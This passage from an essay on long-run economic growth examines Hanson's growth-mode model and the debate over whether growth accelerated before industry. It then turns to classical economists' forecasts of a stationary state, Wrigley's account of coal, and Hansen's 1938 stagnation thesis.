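The substitution parameter is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. In the formula, total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is Y^a / (X^a + Y^a). With Hanson's figures, farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, which is fewer than three farming doublings. Industry's weight makes the same rise in only about 430 years, but that is nearly 70 industrial doublings. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while better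 farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques in turn improved farming.

The slow transition also explains why the two versions give such different doubling times for industry. In the three-mode version, industry's contribution overtakes farming's only in 2020. The 6.3-year doubling time is the speed the world economy would eventually reach if the transition ran to completion, and the economy has never doubled that fast. The 15 years in the other version is roughly the doubling time in Hanson's data at the end of the twentieth century. Those data show faster growth than Roodman's, partly because they include DeLong's extra allowance for new kinds of goods.

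Hanson prefers the three-mode version, but it has matched growth since he published it less closely than the version with four added terms. Its parameters imply average growth of about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019, compared with about 4.6% for the other version. Actual growth was 3.7%, or about 4.4% with DeLong's allowance. Slow recent growth therefore counts against Hanson's preferred model as well as Roodman's.

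### What the modes might be

If the model is right, the next mode should already exist on a small scale before anyone sees it in world output. Projected backward with a doubling time of 15 years, industry would have been just large enough to feed one person in the fifteenth century. Hanson therefore looked for activities that were already growing at about the modern rate while the rest of the economy grew more slowly. Scientific journals have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. This suggested to Hanson, "though only weakly", that the important change was a new way for specialists to develop and share knowledge.

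The economic historian Anton Howes argues that such activities are hard to spot while they are a small part of the economy. Even a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would have had almost no effect on total output, because most of the economy was farming.

Roodman objects to the theory behind the model because, taken literally, it puts the start of every economic revolution among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, with each one growing at its own fixed rate until it became large enough to notice. Growth then depends on the date, whereas in a model with a feedback loop it depends on the state of the economy. Hanson also suggests a less literal interpretation, in which a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This interpretation is easier to believe, but the formula does not include it.

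### From past transitions to a doubling time of weeks

Hanson's forecast assumes that another transition is possible and that it will resemble the earlier ones. The reasoning has three steps.

1. *Measure how much each transition shortened the doubling time.* Hanson includes an earlier era for comparison, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.
2. *Assume that the next speed-up will be about as large.* Each past transition then serves as one sample of what might happen.
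3. *Divide industry's doubling time by each speed-up.* In the three-mode version, the starting point is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks.

| Past transition | Approximate speed-up | Next doubling time if repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 145-fold | 2.3 weeks |

Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate." The precision depends on the choice of formula, however. With the four added terms, the same steps give possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The range is so much wider because this version splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller ones, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. A doubling time of four years means growth of 19% a year. That would be extraordinary by any past standard, but it falls short of the 30% that defines explosive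 growth in Tom Davidson's report on the subject, Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*

Hanson estimated when the next transition might come by counting how many times the economy doubled in each growth mode. If the current mode lasts for about as many doublings as an earlier one did, it should end on one of the following dates.

| What the count uses | If industry lasts as long as an earlier economic mode | If it lasts as long as brain growth |
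|---|---|---|
| Doublings of output, four added terms | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of output, three modes | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| Industry's own doublings from 2020, three modes | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

A new mode was therefore due before Hanson wrote the paper, going by the number of output doublings in his preferred version. Industry had already added more than 9.2 doublings, compared with 8.9 for hunting and 7.6 for farming. The missed dates could mean that a transition is overdue, but they are also evidence that modes do not last for a fixed number of doublings, in which case the count is little help in predicting when this one will end.

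Hanson concluded from a test of his models that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. When he fitted the three-mode version only to data up to 1900, it gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the changeover in 2060 instead of 2020. It therefore predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, when the actual rise was 37-fold. The four added terms predicted a 35-fold rise. The test cannot show whether the model would have predicted the industrial speed-up, because that was already well under way by 1900.

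If the forecast were right, the change would be very sudden. In Hanson's example, a new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047, unless it runs into limits, output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson finds it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change is likely within a century, if one takes the model seriously. The abstract of another version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days.

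Hanson restated the argument for a wider audience in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He used rounder doubling times of about 250,000 years for hunting, 900 for farming and 15 for industry. The two speed-ups were 250-fold and 60-fold, and Hanson wrote that a similar one would make the economy double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 and 250 gives three weeks to three months. Starting from the earlier paper's 6.3 years gives a range closer to the published one.

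In the article, Hanson counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, so a transition again seems "already overdue". If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next transition would come by around 2075. He warns that it would be foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the patterns.

Hanson considers machines that can do most human mental work the most likely cause of the jump. Most inventions improve only one small part of the economy, so even a spectacular one hardly affects total growth. But nearly everything requires human labour, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. This argument is separate from the extrapolation and could be correct even if the pattern of past modes is an accident. The pattern alone would not point to any particular technology.

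### Was growth speeding up before industry?

Everyone in this debate agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but they disagree about the thousands of years before that. If larger populations always produced faster growth, the growth rate should have risen gradually from the time of the first farms. There need not be such a trend if industry was a separate event. The best way to test these views is therefore to look at growth before about 1700, although the data for that period are the worst.

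In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel looked for such a trend by fitting the growth equation from the previous section to the usual population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 1700. He found that B could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth, so the data are too weak to show acceleration. The estimate becomes reliably positive only when the data extend to about 1750.

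The result depends on the method. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B was above zero for most of the period, mainly because of a single observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that observation, the evidence of acceleration before industrialization disappeared again. A jump at the start of farming followed by fairly steady growth would produce the same pattern.

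Including the industrial period does not solve the problem. Garfinkel gives the example of an economy with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Fitting the equation to that history also produces a B above zero, even though growth jumped only once. A positive B for the whole record therefore shows that growth rose, but not whether it rose gradually or in a single jump.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* also finds a change of pattern around 1700. Population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years, and then its growth gradually began to accelerate. Only from about 1700 did it follow the curve that leads to infinity, which the paper attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This combines the two views, since growth accelerates before industry but follows a different rule afterwards.

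### Evidence from separate regions

Archaeologists also study early growth by counting the radiocarbon-dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from each period. They assume that more people leave more remains. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, for example, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly study the growth rates of prehistoric populations and say the causes of those rates are still uncertain after decades of research.

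Garfinkel reviewed several regional population studies. Most show a short, steep rise in population, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming there. In many cases, the population then levels off or falls. During the millennia that contain these rises, population grew about as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from 1 to 1500 CE. This looks more like separate regional episodes than one long acceleration. Adding the regions together could make the world total look smoother than the history of any one place.

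Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that this evidence is practically useless for this question. He had not checked whether researchers dated the start of intensive farming independently or placed it where population began to rise. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied at length to the essay, distrusts radiocarbon counts most when people are changing how they live, because they then leave different kinds of remains. But Roodman called this material his favourite part of the essay and considers it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

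### The Industrial Revolution as a single event

Garfinkel leans toward the view that the Industrial Revolution was a distinct event with its own causes, partly because most prominent economic historians describe it that way. One of them, Robert Allen, argues that a boom in trade and textiles raised English wages. High wages made labour-saving machines worth developing, and cheap coal made them affordable to run. Those machines and the skills that came with them led to further invention, and industrialization later spread abroad. If this is correct, world population explains little about why industry began when and where it did.

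China is a difficult case for the population theory. It had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, but is generally thought to have made little technical progress while Britain industrialized. Its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, which Christiano suggested might indicate acceleration. Garfinkel replied that farmers were growing maize and potatoes from the Americas on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. According to one set of estimates, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter.

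Christiano accepted that the surge was probably temporary, but still thought China had a good chance of growing rapidly within another 500 years or so. In a model like Roodman's, random events can easily shift a takeoff by centuries, so it matters little that Britain went first. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means the model fits almost any account of why industry began in Britain, so such accounts do little to confirm it.

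Garfinkel prefers a looser alternative to continuous acceleration than Hanson's tidy sequence. On this view, growth in each era was irregular but could not exceed some rough upper limit. For example, farming societies were limited because they got almost all their energy from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals. Fossil fuels removed that limit. The eras are real on this view, but there is no reason to expect their growth rates or lengths to follow a formula.

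### Simplicity and its limits

Christiano mainly objects that a sequence of modes has too many adjustable parameters. Hanson's preferred version has eight: three growth rates, three starting sizes and two substitution parameters. Roodman's model has four, including one for the size of random shocks. A model with more parameters will usually fit the past better even if it is wrong. Its initial probability is also spread over many combinations of rates and dates, so each combination starts out less likely. Christiano adds that smooth acceleration is visible in the data since 1500, the only data Garfinkel considers at all reliable, and that three plain exponentials fit those years very badly.

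Garfinkel thinks the point about simplicity is fair but gives similar weight to what historians know about how the eras differed. Farming societies could accumulate land and draft animals, unlike wandering hunters, and industrial societies have organized research, fast transport and fossil fuels. Christiano replies that a longer list of differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because something would have to make them all change together. Allen's account gives a reason for some of them to do so. Garfinkel also argues that a transition spreading unevenly between countries over several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials in the data since 1500, and that the arrival of American crops distorts those data.

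Hanson's model has more parameters than Roodman's. This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's exact numbers but a weaker reason to reject jumps altogether, because Roodman's model has systematic errors.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel's essay concentrates on testing Kremer's B of 1, although growth accelerates with any B above zero. Garfinkel agreed that this was a valid criticism. It matters because the regression's range for B, −0.2 to 0.5, rules out Kremer's value but includes both steady growth and substantial acceleration.

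Roodman also argues that testing which model fits better requires specifying how errors should behave, for example that they should not all fall on the same side of the curve for a century. Otherwise any curve can match any history, because the modeller can put every discrepancy down to error. Hanson reports average errors but doesn't specify how they should behave, so nobody can say how improbable the actual record would be if the model were true. Roodman also knew of no simple theory in which the state of an economy produces episodes of this kind. Garfinkel points to models with two sectors, such as farming and industry, in which growth speeds up once technology makes the second sector worthwhile. These models show that a jump is possible in theory, but they do not predict a series of jumps.

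### Another jump remains possible

Even if growth has always come in episodes, there could still be another one. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman notes that Hanson's model, though it differs from his own, also predicts enormous changes within a century. Hanson's model can even produce an infinite economy. If every growth mode lasts for eight doublings and grows 150 times as fast as the one before, a mode in which the economy doubles every 6.3 years lasts about 50 years, the next lasts four months, and the one after that lasts less than a day. Infinitely many modes would then fit into 51 years, though Hanson expects physical limits to stop the process long before that.

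Garfinkel agrees that the episodic view leaves a substantial chance of further acceleration. If the growth rate has jumped twice, a forecaster with no other evidence might put the probability of at least one more jump above 50%, but couldn't say when it would happen. Holden Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that his case for taking explosive growth seriously would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of separate modes, but would still hold. He also sees no strong reason why modes should follow a regular pattern, and regards Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess about what would happen if they did.

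### What a forecaster would expect

The models imply different paths for growth over the coming decades. If growth accelerates continuously at the pace Roodman estimated, it should rise from 3.7% to roughly 5.4% after output doubles once more. Under Hanson's model, growth could stay near its present rate, or climb slowly if the industrial transition is incomplete, and then jump within the space of a few years. After the jump, the doubling time could be anything from about a week to four years, but the model cannot reliably predict when the jump would happen. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event, there may be no further jump, and growth could slow as population levels off or important inventions become scarcer.

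Two or three transitions are too few to tell whether growth jumped between separate eras or followed a smooth trend with large random shocks. Such shocks will occasionally produce bursts that look like separate eras, and real jumps can look smooth if they spread slowly from region to region. Even the number of transitions is uncertain, since one version of Hanson's model has a single industrial speed-up and the other has two.

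The oldest transition adds very little information. Hunting gets nearly nine doublings only if the era starts two million years ago. The older population figures that Roodman uses start at one million BCE and give fewer than five doublings before 25,000 BCE, at about the same speed. Roodman also found an apparent arithmetic error in the source of Hanson's figure for 750,000 BCE. The density and land area given there imply 9.65 million people instead of half a million. That would be more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE, so there would have been no growth over the intervening 740,000 years.

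If world growth stays at 3% or less for several more decades, continuous acceleration will look increasingly unlikely. But a jump to a new mode, as in Hanson's model, would remain possible, because growth within a mode can be steady right up to the transition.

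## What economists expected during the Industrial Revolution

Unlike the first farmers, people who lived through the Industrial Revolution left written forecasts. Three of the most influential writers were Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, later known as classical economists. Their main works appeared in 1776, 1798 and 1817, while Britain was becoming the first industrial country. All three expected growth to reach a limit that became known as the stationary state, in which capital, population and output stop growing.

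The economic historian E. A. Wrigley writes in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* that economists of the time were "unanimous in dismissing the possibility" of what later generations called an industrial revolution. Whether they should have known better depends on their reasons and the evidence they had.

### Land, population and the end of growth

In classical theory, production needs land, labour and capital (the tools, buildings and materials that people pay for out of savings). Labour and capital can keep increasing, but land cannot. This limited much more than food, because wool, leather and timber also came from the land, and for centuries ironmasters had smelted their ore with charcoal, which is made from wood. A country that wanted more cloth or iron had to give up cropland for sheep or trees.

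Farmers use the best land first. In the chapter *Of the Profits of Stock* in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith (1776) describes settlers who begin with fertile soil near the coast and rivers, where profits are high. Later they have to accept poorer land farther away, where profits are lower. A growing population can also work its old fields harder, but this brings diminishing returns, meaning that each extra worker adds less grain than the one before.

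In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus (1798) argued that labourers would not keep the gains from growth. Unchecked, population grows exponentially, while the food supply at best grows by the same amount each generation. If both start at 1, and every 25 years population doubles while food increases by 1, then after a century population would be 16 and food 5. Population cannot outgrow the food supply for long, so the gap never gets that large. When wages rise above what a family needs, more children survive, more workers compete for jobs, and wages fall back.

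Ricardo combined the two ideas and worked out who would gain and who would lose. To illustrate his reasoning with an invented example, an island has five estates of equal size. Each needs ten families to work it, and each family needs 6 sacks of grain a year, so wages come to 60 sacks per estate. The estates yield 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 sacks a year. Farmers compete to rent the land, so the owner of a good estate can charge the full difference between its harvest and that of the worst estate in use. Every farmer is then left with the same profit, which equals the harvest on the worst estate in use minus 60 sacks of wages.

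| Families | Total harvest | Harvest per family | Wages | Rent | Profit on each estate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 120 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 270 | 9 | 180 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 340 | 8.5 | 240 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 400 | 8 | 300 | 100 | 0 |

Profit gives farmers the money and the incentive to expand. Once profit reaches zero, nobody clears more land or hires more workers, and the population stops growing. Labourers live no better than they did at the start, while landlords take a quarter of the harvest.

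Now suppose a better plough raises every harvest by a fifth. The worst estate yields 72 sacks instead of 60, so its farmer makes a profit and growth resumes. A sixth estate, which would have yielded 50 sacks before, now yields 60. Once ten more families settle there, profit falls back to zero. The island supports 60 families instead of 50, but each still earns 6 sacks.

The classical economists knew about such improvements and expected them to postpone the end of growth. But if improvements such as new ploughs kept coming, they could postpone it indefinitely, and the theory did not determine how fast they would arrive. Ricardo was still confident that growth would end. In a passage Wrigley quotes, he wrote that falling returns would become permanent through "the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land."

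### Holland as a preview of England

Smith also had evidence from Holland, which he thought was approaching the point at which a country has its "full complement of riches." He could not measure profits directly, so he used interest rates, reasoning that people pay a lot to borrow only where they can make a lot with the money. Rates in the American and West Indian colonies were 6% to 8%. Good private borrowers paid about 5% in Scotland, 3.5% to 4.5% in England and 3% in Holland, where the government paid only 2%. Holland was also richer than England for its size and population. Smith inferred that the Dutch had more savings than they could invest profitably at home.

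Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, thinks Smith was right to see England as following the Dutch. About 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture in the 1670s, a share England reached only around 1800. The share of Dutch people living in towns of at least 5,000 rose from 24.7% in 1600 to 33.9% in 1700. Dutch growth then slowed, and by 1800 the share had fallen to 29.5%, close to England's 27.5%. Anyone who used the Dutch economy, the most advanced of the previous century, as a guide would have expected England to stall as well.

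### How coal removed the limit

Wrigley restates Ricardo's argument in terms of energy, which farming societies got almost entirely from plants. Plants capture only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the energy in sunlight. By Wrigley's figures, plants in the United Kingdom could supply at most as much energy each year as about 40 million tons of coal, and people could use only part of that. British mines produced 287 million tons of coal in 1913, their peak year.

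Coal is the remains of plants that grew some 300 million years ago, so using it as fuel takes up almost no land. Wrigley cites an estimate that one ton of coal a year replaces a hectare of woodland. By that estimate, annual British output in the early nineteenth century, over 20 million tons, provided as much energy as some 20 million hectares of woodland, close to the total area of Great Britain (about 23 million hectares).

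Wrigley's article for VoxEU gives estimates of energy use in England and Wales over three centuries. The table separates coal from everything else.

| Period | Energy from all other sources (terajoules a year) | Energy from coal | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 58,200 | 6,930 | 11% |
| 1600–09 | 63,520 | 14,540 | 19% |
| 1650–59 | 77,760 | 39,060 | 33% |
| 1700–09 | 84,940 | 84,000 | 50% |
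| 1750–59 | 90,040 | 140,810 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 108,400 | 408,680 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 146,200 | 1,689,100 | 92% |

Energy from sources other than coal rose only two and a half times in three centuries, while total energy use rose 28-fold. On Wrigley's interpretation, the classical economists described earlier economies correctly, but their theory was ceasing to apply to England as they wrote it. He argues that coal kept growth from dying away as earlier bursts had, not that it suddenly made growth faster.

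Coal had overtaken all other sources of energy combined by the early eighteenth century, so Smith would have known about it. But at first people used it only for heat. It could replace firewood under a salt pan, but horses and people still did most of the mechanical work, and both needed food from the land. Coal couldn't do that work until engineers had developed an efficient steam engine, and James Watt's improved engine was only just entering commercial use in 1776.

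The best evidence for Wrigley's view is that output per person kept rising while the population surged. In the 1690s the statistician Gregory King estimated that England's population would take about 600 years to double. By the early nineteenth century it was growing by about 1.7% a year, fast enough to double in just over 40 years. Earlier experience suggested that such growth would push incomes down sharply.

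The argument is harder to prove for coal, because nobody can observe how England would have grown without it. The Dutch also had a large store of energy, in peat, but their growth still stalled. Wrigley replies that peat holds thousands of years of plant growth, compared with millions in coal, so it could sustain economic growth only temporarily.

### Mill and Jevons

The expectation that growth would reach a limit persisted after the conditions that inspired it had changed. John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of the mid-nineteenth century, argued in 1848 that manufacturers got all their materials from the land. In a passage that Wrigley quotes, he concluded that diminishing returns must "in the last resort" apply to manufacturing too. By then coal already supplied about nine-tenths of the country's energy.

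Mill was less gloomy than Ricardo. He thought that new techniques and investment abroad kept delaying the stationary state. He also thought that life in it could be pleasant, with people having limited population growth and spending less effort on getting ahead.

William Stanley Jevons thought coal, rather than farmland, would limit Britain's growth. In *The Coal Question* (1865), he calculated that British coal consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961. Long before then, miners would have to dig deeper at rising cost, another case of diminishing returns. Jevons considered several substitutes for coal and found none that could match it, so he expected Britain's growth to slow within a century.

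Jevons was right that coal use couldn't keep growing at 3.5% a year. British coal output peaked at about a ninth of the figure he calculated for 1961. But he wrongly assumed that prosperity depended on that growth. British incomes kept rising long after coal production began to fall, as people switched to oil and gas and learned to get more from each ton of fuel.

### Contemporaries who expected more

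In 1830 the historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a book by the poet Robert Southey, who believed that ordinary people had been happier before the Reformation and that the country was heading for ruin. Macaulay answered that many labourers in the sixteenth century had eaten barley or worse, while paupers in his own day ate wheat bread, and that machines had made manufactured goods cheaper. His main evidence was that people were living longer, which he thought impossible if their physical condition was getting worse.

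Macaulay also noted that from 1640 to 1783, prominent people had repeatedly warned that the country could not bear its taxes or debts, and each time it had grown rich enough to bear much larger ones. He conceded that he could not prove the pessimists of 1830 wrong, but pointed out that their predecessors had been just as sure, with equally good reasons.

Macaulay then imagined Britain in 1930, with fifty million people better fed, clothed and housed than the English of 1830. Every home would have machines that worked on principles not yet discovered, railways would be the only roads, and the national debt would seem trifling. He said his readers would think this picture insane, and denied that he was prophesying.

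The population of the British Isles in 1930 was about 49 million, and its people were much better off. He predicted the general direction well, but he was wrong about roads, because he did not foresee the car, and about the debt, which the First World War had made enormous.

One weakness of his method is that it extends a long record of improvement into the future without explaining what will keep it going. A Dutch writer in 1670 could have pointed to a similar record, just before Dutch growth stalled.

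Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical computers, did offer an explanation in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He argued that while physical forces such as gravity weaken with distance, knowledge makes further discovery easier as it grows. He suggested that human power over the material world might therefore grow "with an ever-accelerating force", though he admitted that this might seem only faintly connected with past experience. The same feedback loop drives the modern models in which growth speeds up continuously.

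Babbage also saw that machines could add to the workforce without adding to the demand for food. Steam, he wrote, had already given Britain "millions of hands." He gave a smaller example from the new railway between Manchester and Liverpool. Half a million passengers a year each saved at least an hour, or 50,000 ten-hour working days altogether. This was like adding 167 men to the workforce without having to feed them. In Ricardo's theory, by contrast, growth requires more labourers, and feeding them means farming worse land.

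Malthus had already attacked this sort of optimism in 1798. He thought that recent discoveries had produced "a kind of mental intoxication", and that people were assuming progress had no limit because nobody could say where the limit was. Breeders could keep producing sheep with smaller heads, for example, and nobody could say exactly how small the heads would get, but they would never be as small as a rat's.

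Babbage's book contains a good answer, although he was discussing exports of machinery and not replying to Malthus. He accepted that any one kind of machine might get so close to perfection that further improvement would be nearly hopeless, but he thought this could not happen to all kinds at once. Total output can therefore keep growing as people move from exhausted techniques to new ones. His argument doesn't show how quickly new techniques will arrive.

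Babbage was also more hopeful about fuel than Jevons would be three decades later. He accepted that the world's coal might run out, but he expected people to find other sources of heat and power long before then. He suggested tides and hot springs, and had measured the springs on the Italian island of Ischia himself. He also imagined that Icelanders might one day export power from their volcanoes.

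Optimists made mistakes too. Babbage quotes from a parliamentary committee on whether to let manufacturers export machines. Witnesses reported almost daily improvements, and one said that a cotton manufacturer who had left Manchester seven years earlier could not compete there unless he had kept up with them. The committee had good evidence of fast technical change, but it also reported several witnesses' opinion that Britain would keep its industrial lead "for ages." Germany and the United States had successfully challenged that lead by the end of the century.

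### What the figures would have shown

Nobody in Smith's or Ricardo's day had regular statistics for the whole economy. Such figures might have misled them anyway, because growth was slow by later standards.

Modern estimates of British economic growth during the Industrial Revolution have fallen. In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole calculated that British output per person rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Wrigley shows that Nicholas Crafts's revised figures, published in 1985, imply a rise of only 29%.

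| Period | Growth of output per person a year, Crafts's estimates |
|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.31% |
| 1760–80 | 0.01% |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35% |
| 1801–31 | 0.52% |

Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* during two decades when output per person barely rose. When Malthus wrote, output per person was growing only slightly faster than in the early eighteenth century. Growth in total output rose from 0.69% a year in 1700–60 to 1.32% in 1780–1801, but most of that increase came from faster population growth, which was what Malthus was worried about.

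As with a new sector in Hanson's model, fast-growing industries were still too small to have much effect on total output. Wrigley repeats an example by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which a modern sector starts with 10% of output and grows by 4% a year while the rest grows by 1%. The two sectors take 74 years to reach the same size, slightly longer than the 72 years between Smith's book and Mill's. Even then, the economy grows by only 2.5% a year.

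A more recent study uses a different method. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from wages and population between 1250 and 1870. The basic idea fits in one equation:

wage = (1 − α) × productivity × (land / workers)^α

The wage is in real terms, meaning what it can buy, and α measures how strongly a shortage of land holds wages down. To estimate α, Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s. Between those decades, the Black Death killed a large part of the population, and wages rose. They skip the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their old level. In the simplest version of their model, α is 0.70, so a doubling of the population cuts wages by 38% unless productivity rises.

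Once α is known, any change in wages not due to population must come from productivity. England's wages and population were both almost exactly the same in 1630 as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed in between. Soon afterwards, wages and population began to rise together.

The study's main estimates come from a fuller model that includes capital and lets land become less important after 1760. Productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Even the fastest of these rates is only about 0.5% a year. At 2% a decade, productivity rises only about 8% over a forty-year working life, which a few bad harvests could easily obscure.

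These numbers depend on the model. An earlier series by Gregory Clark, based on wages, rents and returns on capital, shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500, a result that agrees better with separate evidence from farming.

Wages would have misled observers even more than output. In the study's main series, real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, and in two other series they kept stagnating for a few decades into the nineteenth century. Historians call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1845 that employers were taking the gains from industry. Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the pause mainly to rapid population growth. If they are right, the process Malthus described was still holding wages down when he wrote, and labourers'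 pay seemed to confirm his theory.

The study also supports part of Wrigley's argument. Rents rose only modestly after 1760, although labour and capital were growing very fast. Under Ricardo's theory, rents should have risen much more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that land was quickly becoming less important, and that this explains much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution. But productivity began to rise around 1600, when coal supplied less than a fifth of England's energy and no steam engines were in use. Something other than coal must therefore have started the growth, though coal may explain why it continued.

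Their results also suggest that the classical theory was too strict even for the past. Malthus was right that higher incomes raised population growth, but the effect was much weaker than he thought. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and the population took more than a century to recover half of its losses from a plague. Wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for generations.

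Trends in world output would not have helped much either, since output in 1820 was surprisingly high even for Roodman's model of accelerating growth. The best evidence of change was in particular places and industries, such as the Manchester cotton mills, and people took time to see these changes as parts of one event. French writers were using the phrase "industrial revolution" by the 1820s and 1830s, and Engels used it in German in 1845. It became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884.

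### Were the economists blind?

Some historians of economic thought reject the claim that economists of the time failed to see the growth around them. They think the stationary state was meant either as a distant prospect or as a way to work out where certain forces would lead if nothing offset them, not as a forecast of the near future.

Much in Smith's text supports the first reading. Directly after describing a country that has become as rich as it can, he writes that "perhaps no country has ever yet arrived at this degree of opulence." He thought China had stopped growing long ago, but only because bad laws and restrictions on foreign trade kept it far poorer than its soil and climate allowed. He wrote that England's wealth had been growing since Henry VIII's time and seemed to be growing "faster and faster." He also argued that a rich country's capital may grow faster after profits have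 fallen, because a large stock of capital with small profits can grow faster than a small stock with large ones.

Smith noticed that growth had sped up, and he set no date for its end. He also knew that acquiring more land and trade could postpone that end. When Britain gained territory in North America and the West Indies, the new opportunities raised profits and interest rates at home. But he did not consider that production might come to depend much less on land.

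The second reading suits Ricardo better. He used his theory to argue against the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. On the island in the example, a farmer who can buy grain cheaply from abroad does not need the fifth estate, so profits stay up and growth continues. The stationary state is then a warning about what protection would bring on sooner. But the warning still includes a prediction, that growth will end once foreign land runs short too. Ricardo's appeal to the laws of nature also suggests that he thought the limit was real.

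The defence therefore shows that Smith and Ricardo did not predict an imminent halt to growth, and that Smith did notice growth. It does not support their view of what would limit growth. They thought that the supply of land would eventually stop growth and that a rising population would absorb most lasting wage gains, but neither happened in Britain over the next two centuries. The more general claim that growth must eventually end remains untested, and because it gives no date, no amount of further growth could disprove it.

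Wrigley's statement that only Karl Marx's generation understood the new age also needs qualifying. Macaulay and Babbage described much of it in the early 1830s, when Marx was a teenager. They had more evidence than Smith, who wrote more than half a century earlier and never saw a steam railway. But Mill had even more evidence than they did, and he still thought that the limits of the land would ultimately constrain manufacturing.

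## Twentieth-century forecasts that expected too little growth or too much

Twentieth-century economists had much better evidence than Smith or Ricardo. By the 1930s statisticians were estimating national income annually, and industrial growth had already lasted more than a century. Yet some forecasters expected growth to die away just before the fastest growth on record, while others expected surges that never came, as von Foerster's group did for population.

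### Hansen on stagnation

In December 1938, the Harvard economist Alvin Hansen told the American Economic Association that the great era of expansion was ending. He had good reason to think so. American output had fallen by more than 25% between 1929 and 1933, grown strongly until 1937, and then slipped back into recession (Andolfatto, 2016, *Alvin Hansen's Secular Stagnation*). In his address, printed as *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* (1939), Hansen called the problem secular (long-term) stagnation. He expected recoveries to keep failing early and unemployment to stay high.

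He argued that money people save creates no demand for goods unless someone else borrows and spends it, usually on buildings or machines. Suppose that at full employment people earn $100 and save $15, but businesses want to invest only $9. Goods worth $6 go unsold, firms lay off workers, and income falls. If people save 30 cents less for every dollar of income they lose, income has to fall by $20 before saving matches investment. Income can then stay at $80, with many people out of work.

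Hansen thought investment had been high in the nineteenth century because of population growth, new territory and new inventions. By his rough estimate, population growth accounted for 40% of investment in western Europe and 60% in the United States, since more people needed more houses, waterworks and factories. But the American population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s and was growing only half as fast in the 1930s, and the best forecasts for the 1940s were for a third of the 1920s increase. No important empty land was left to settle. That left inventions as the remaining source of investment, and no new industry as large as railways or cars had appeared in the 1930s.

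The United States gained about 19 million people in the 1940s, not the five or six million forecast, and even more in the 1950s. Unemployment averaged less than 5% in the 25 years after the war, and income per person grew at least as fast as before.

The rest of the argument is harder to judge. Hansen saw no reason to assume that the age of great new industries was over, but he saw no guarantee that new ones would arrive in time. He also thought that public spending could make up for some of the missing investment. After the war the federal government was far larger than it had been in the 1930s, so nobody can say how private investment alone would have done. O'Rourke (2016), in *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?*, finds that the argument made sense in its interwar setting. Backhouse and Boianovsky, in *Secular stagnation*, count economists' uses of the term "secular stagnation"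 and find that they rose until 1950, then declined. The term became popular again after 2013, following another deep recession.

### Samuelson on unemployment after the war

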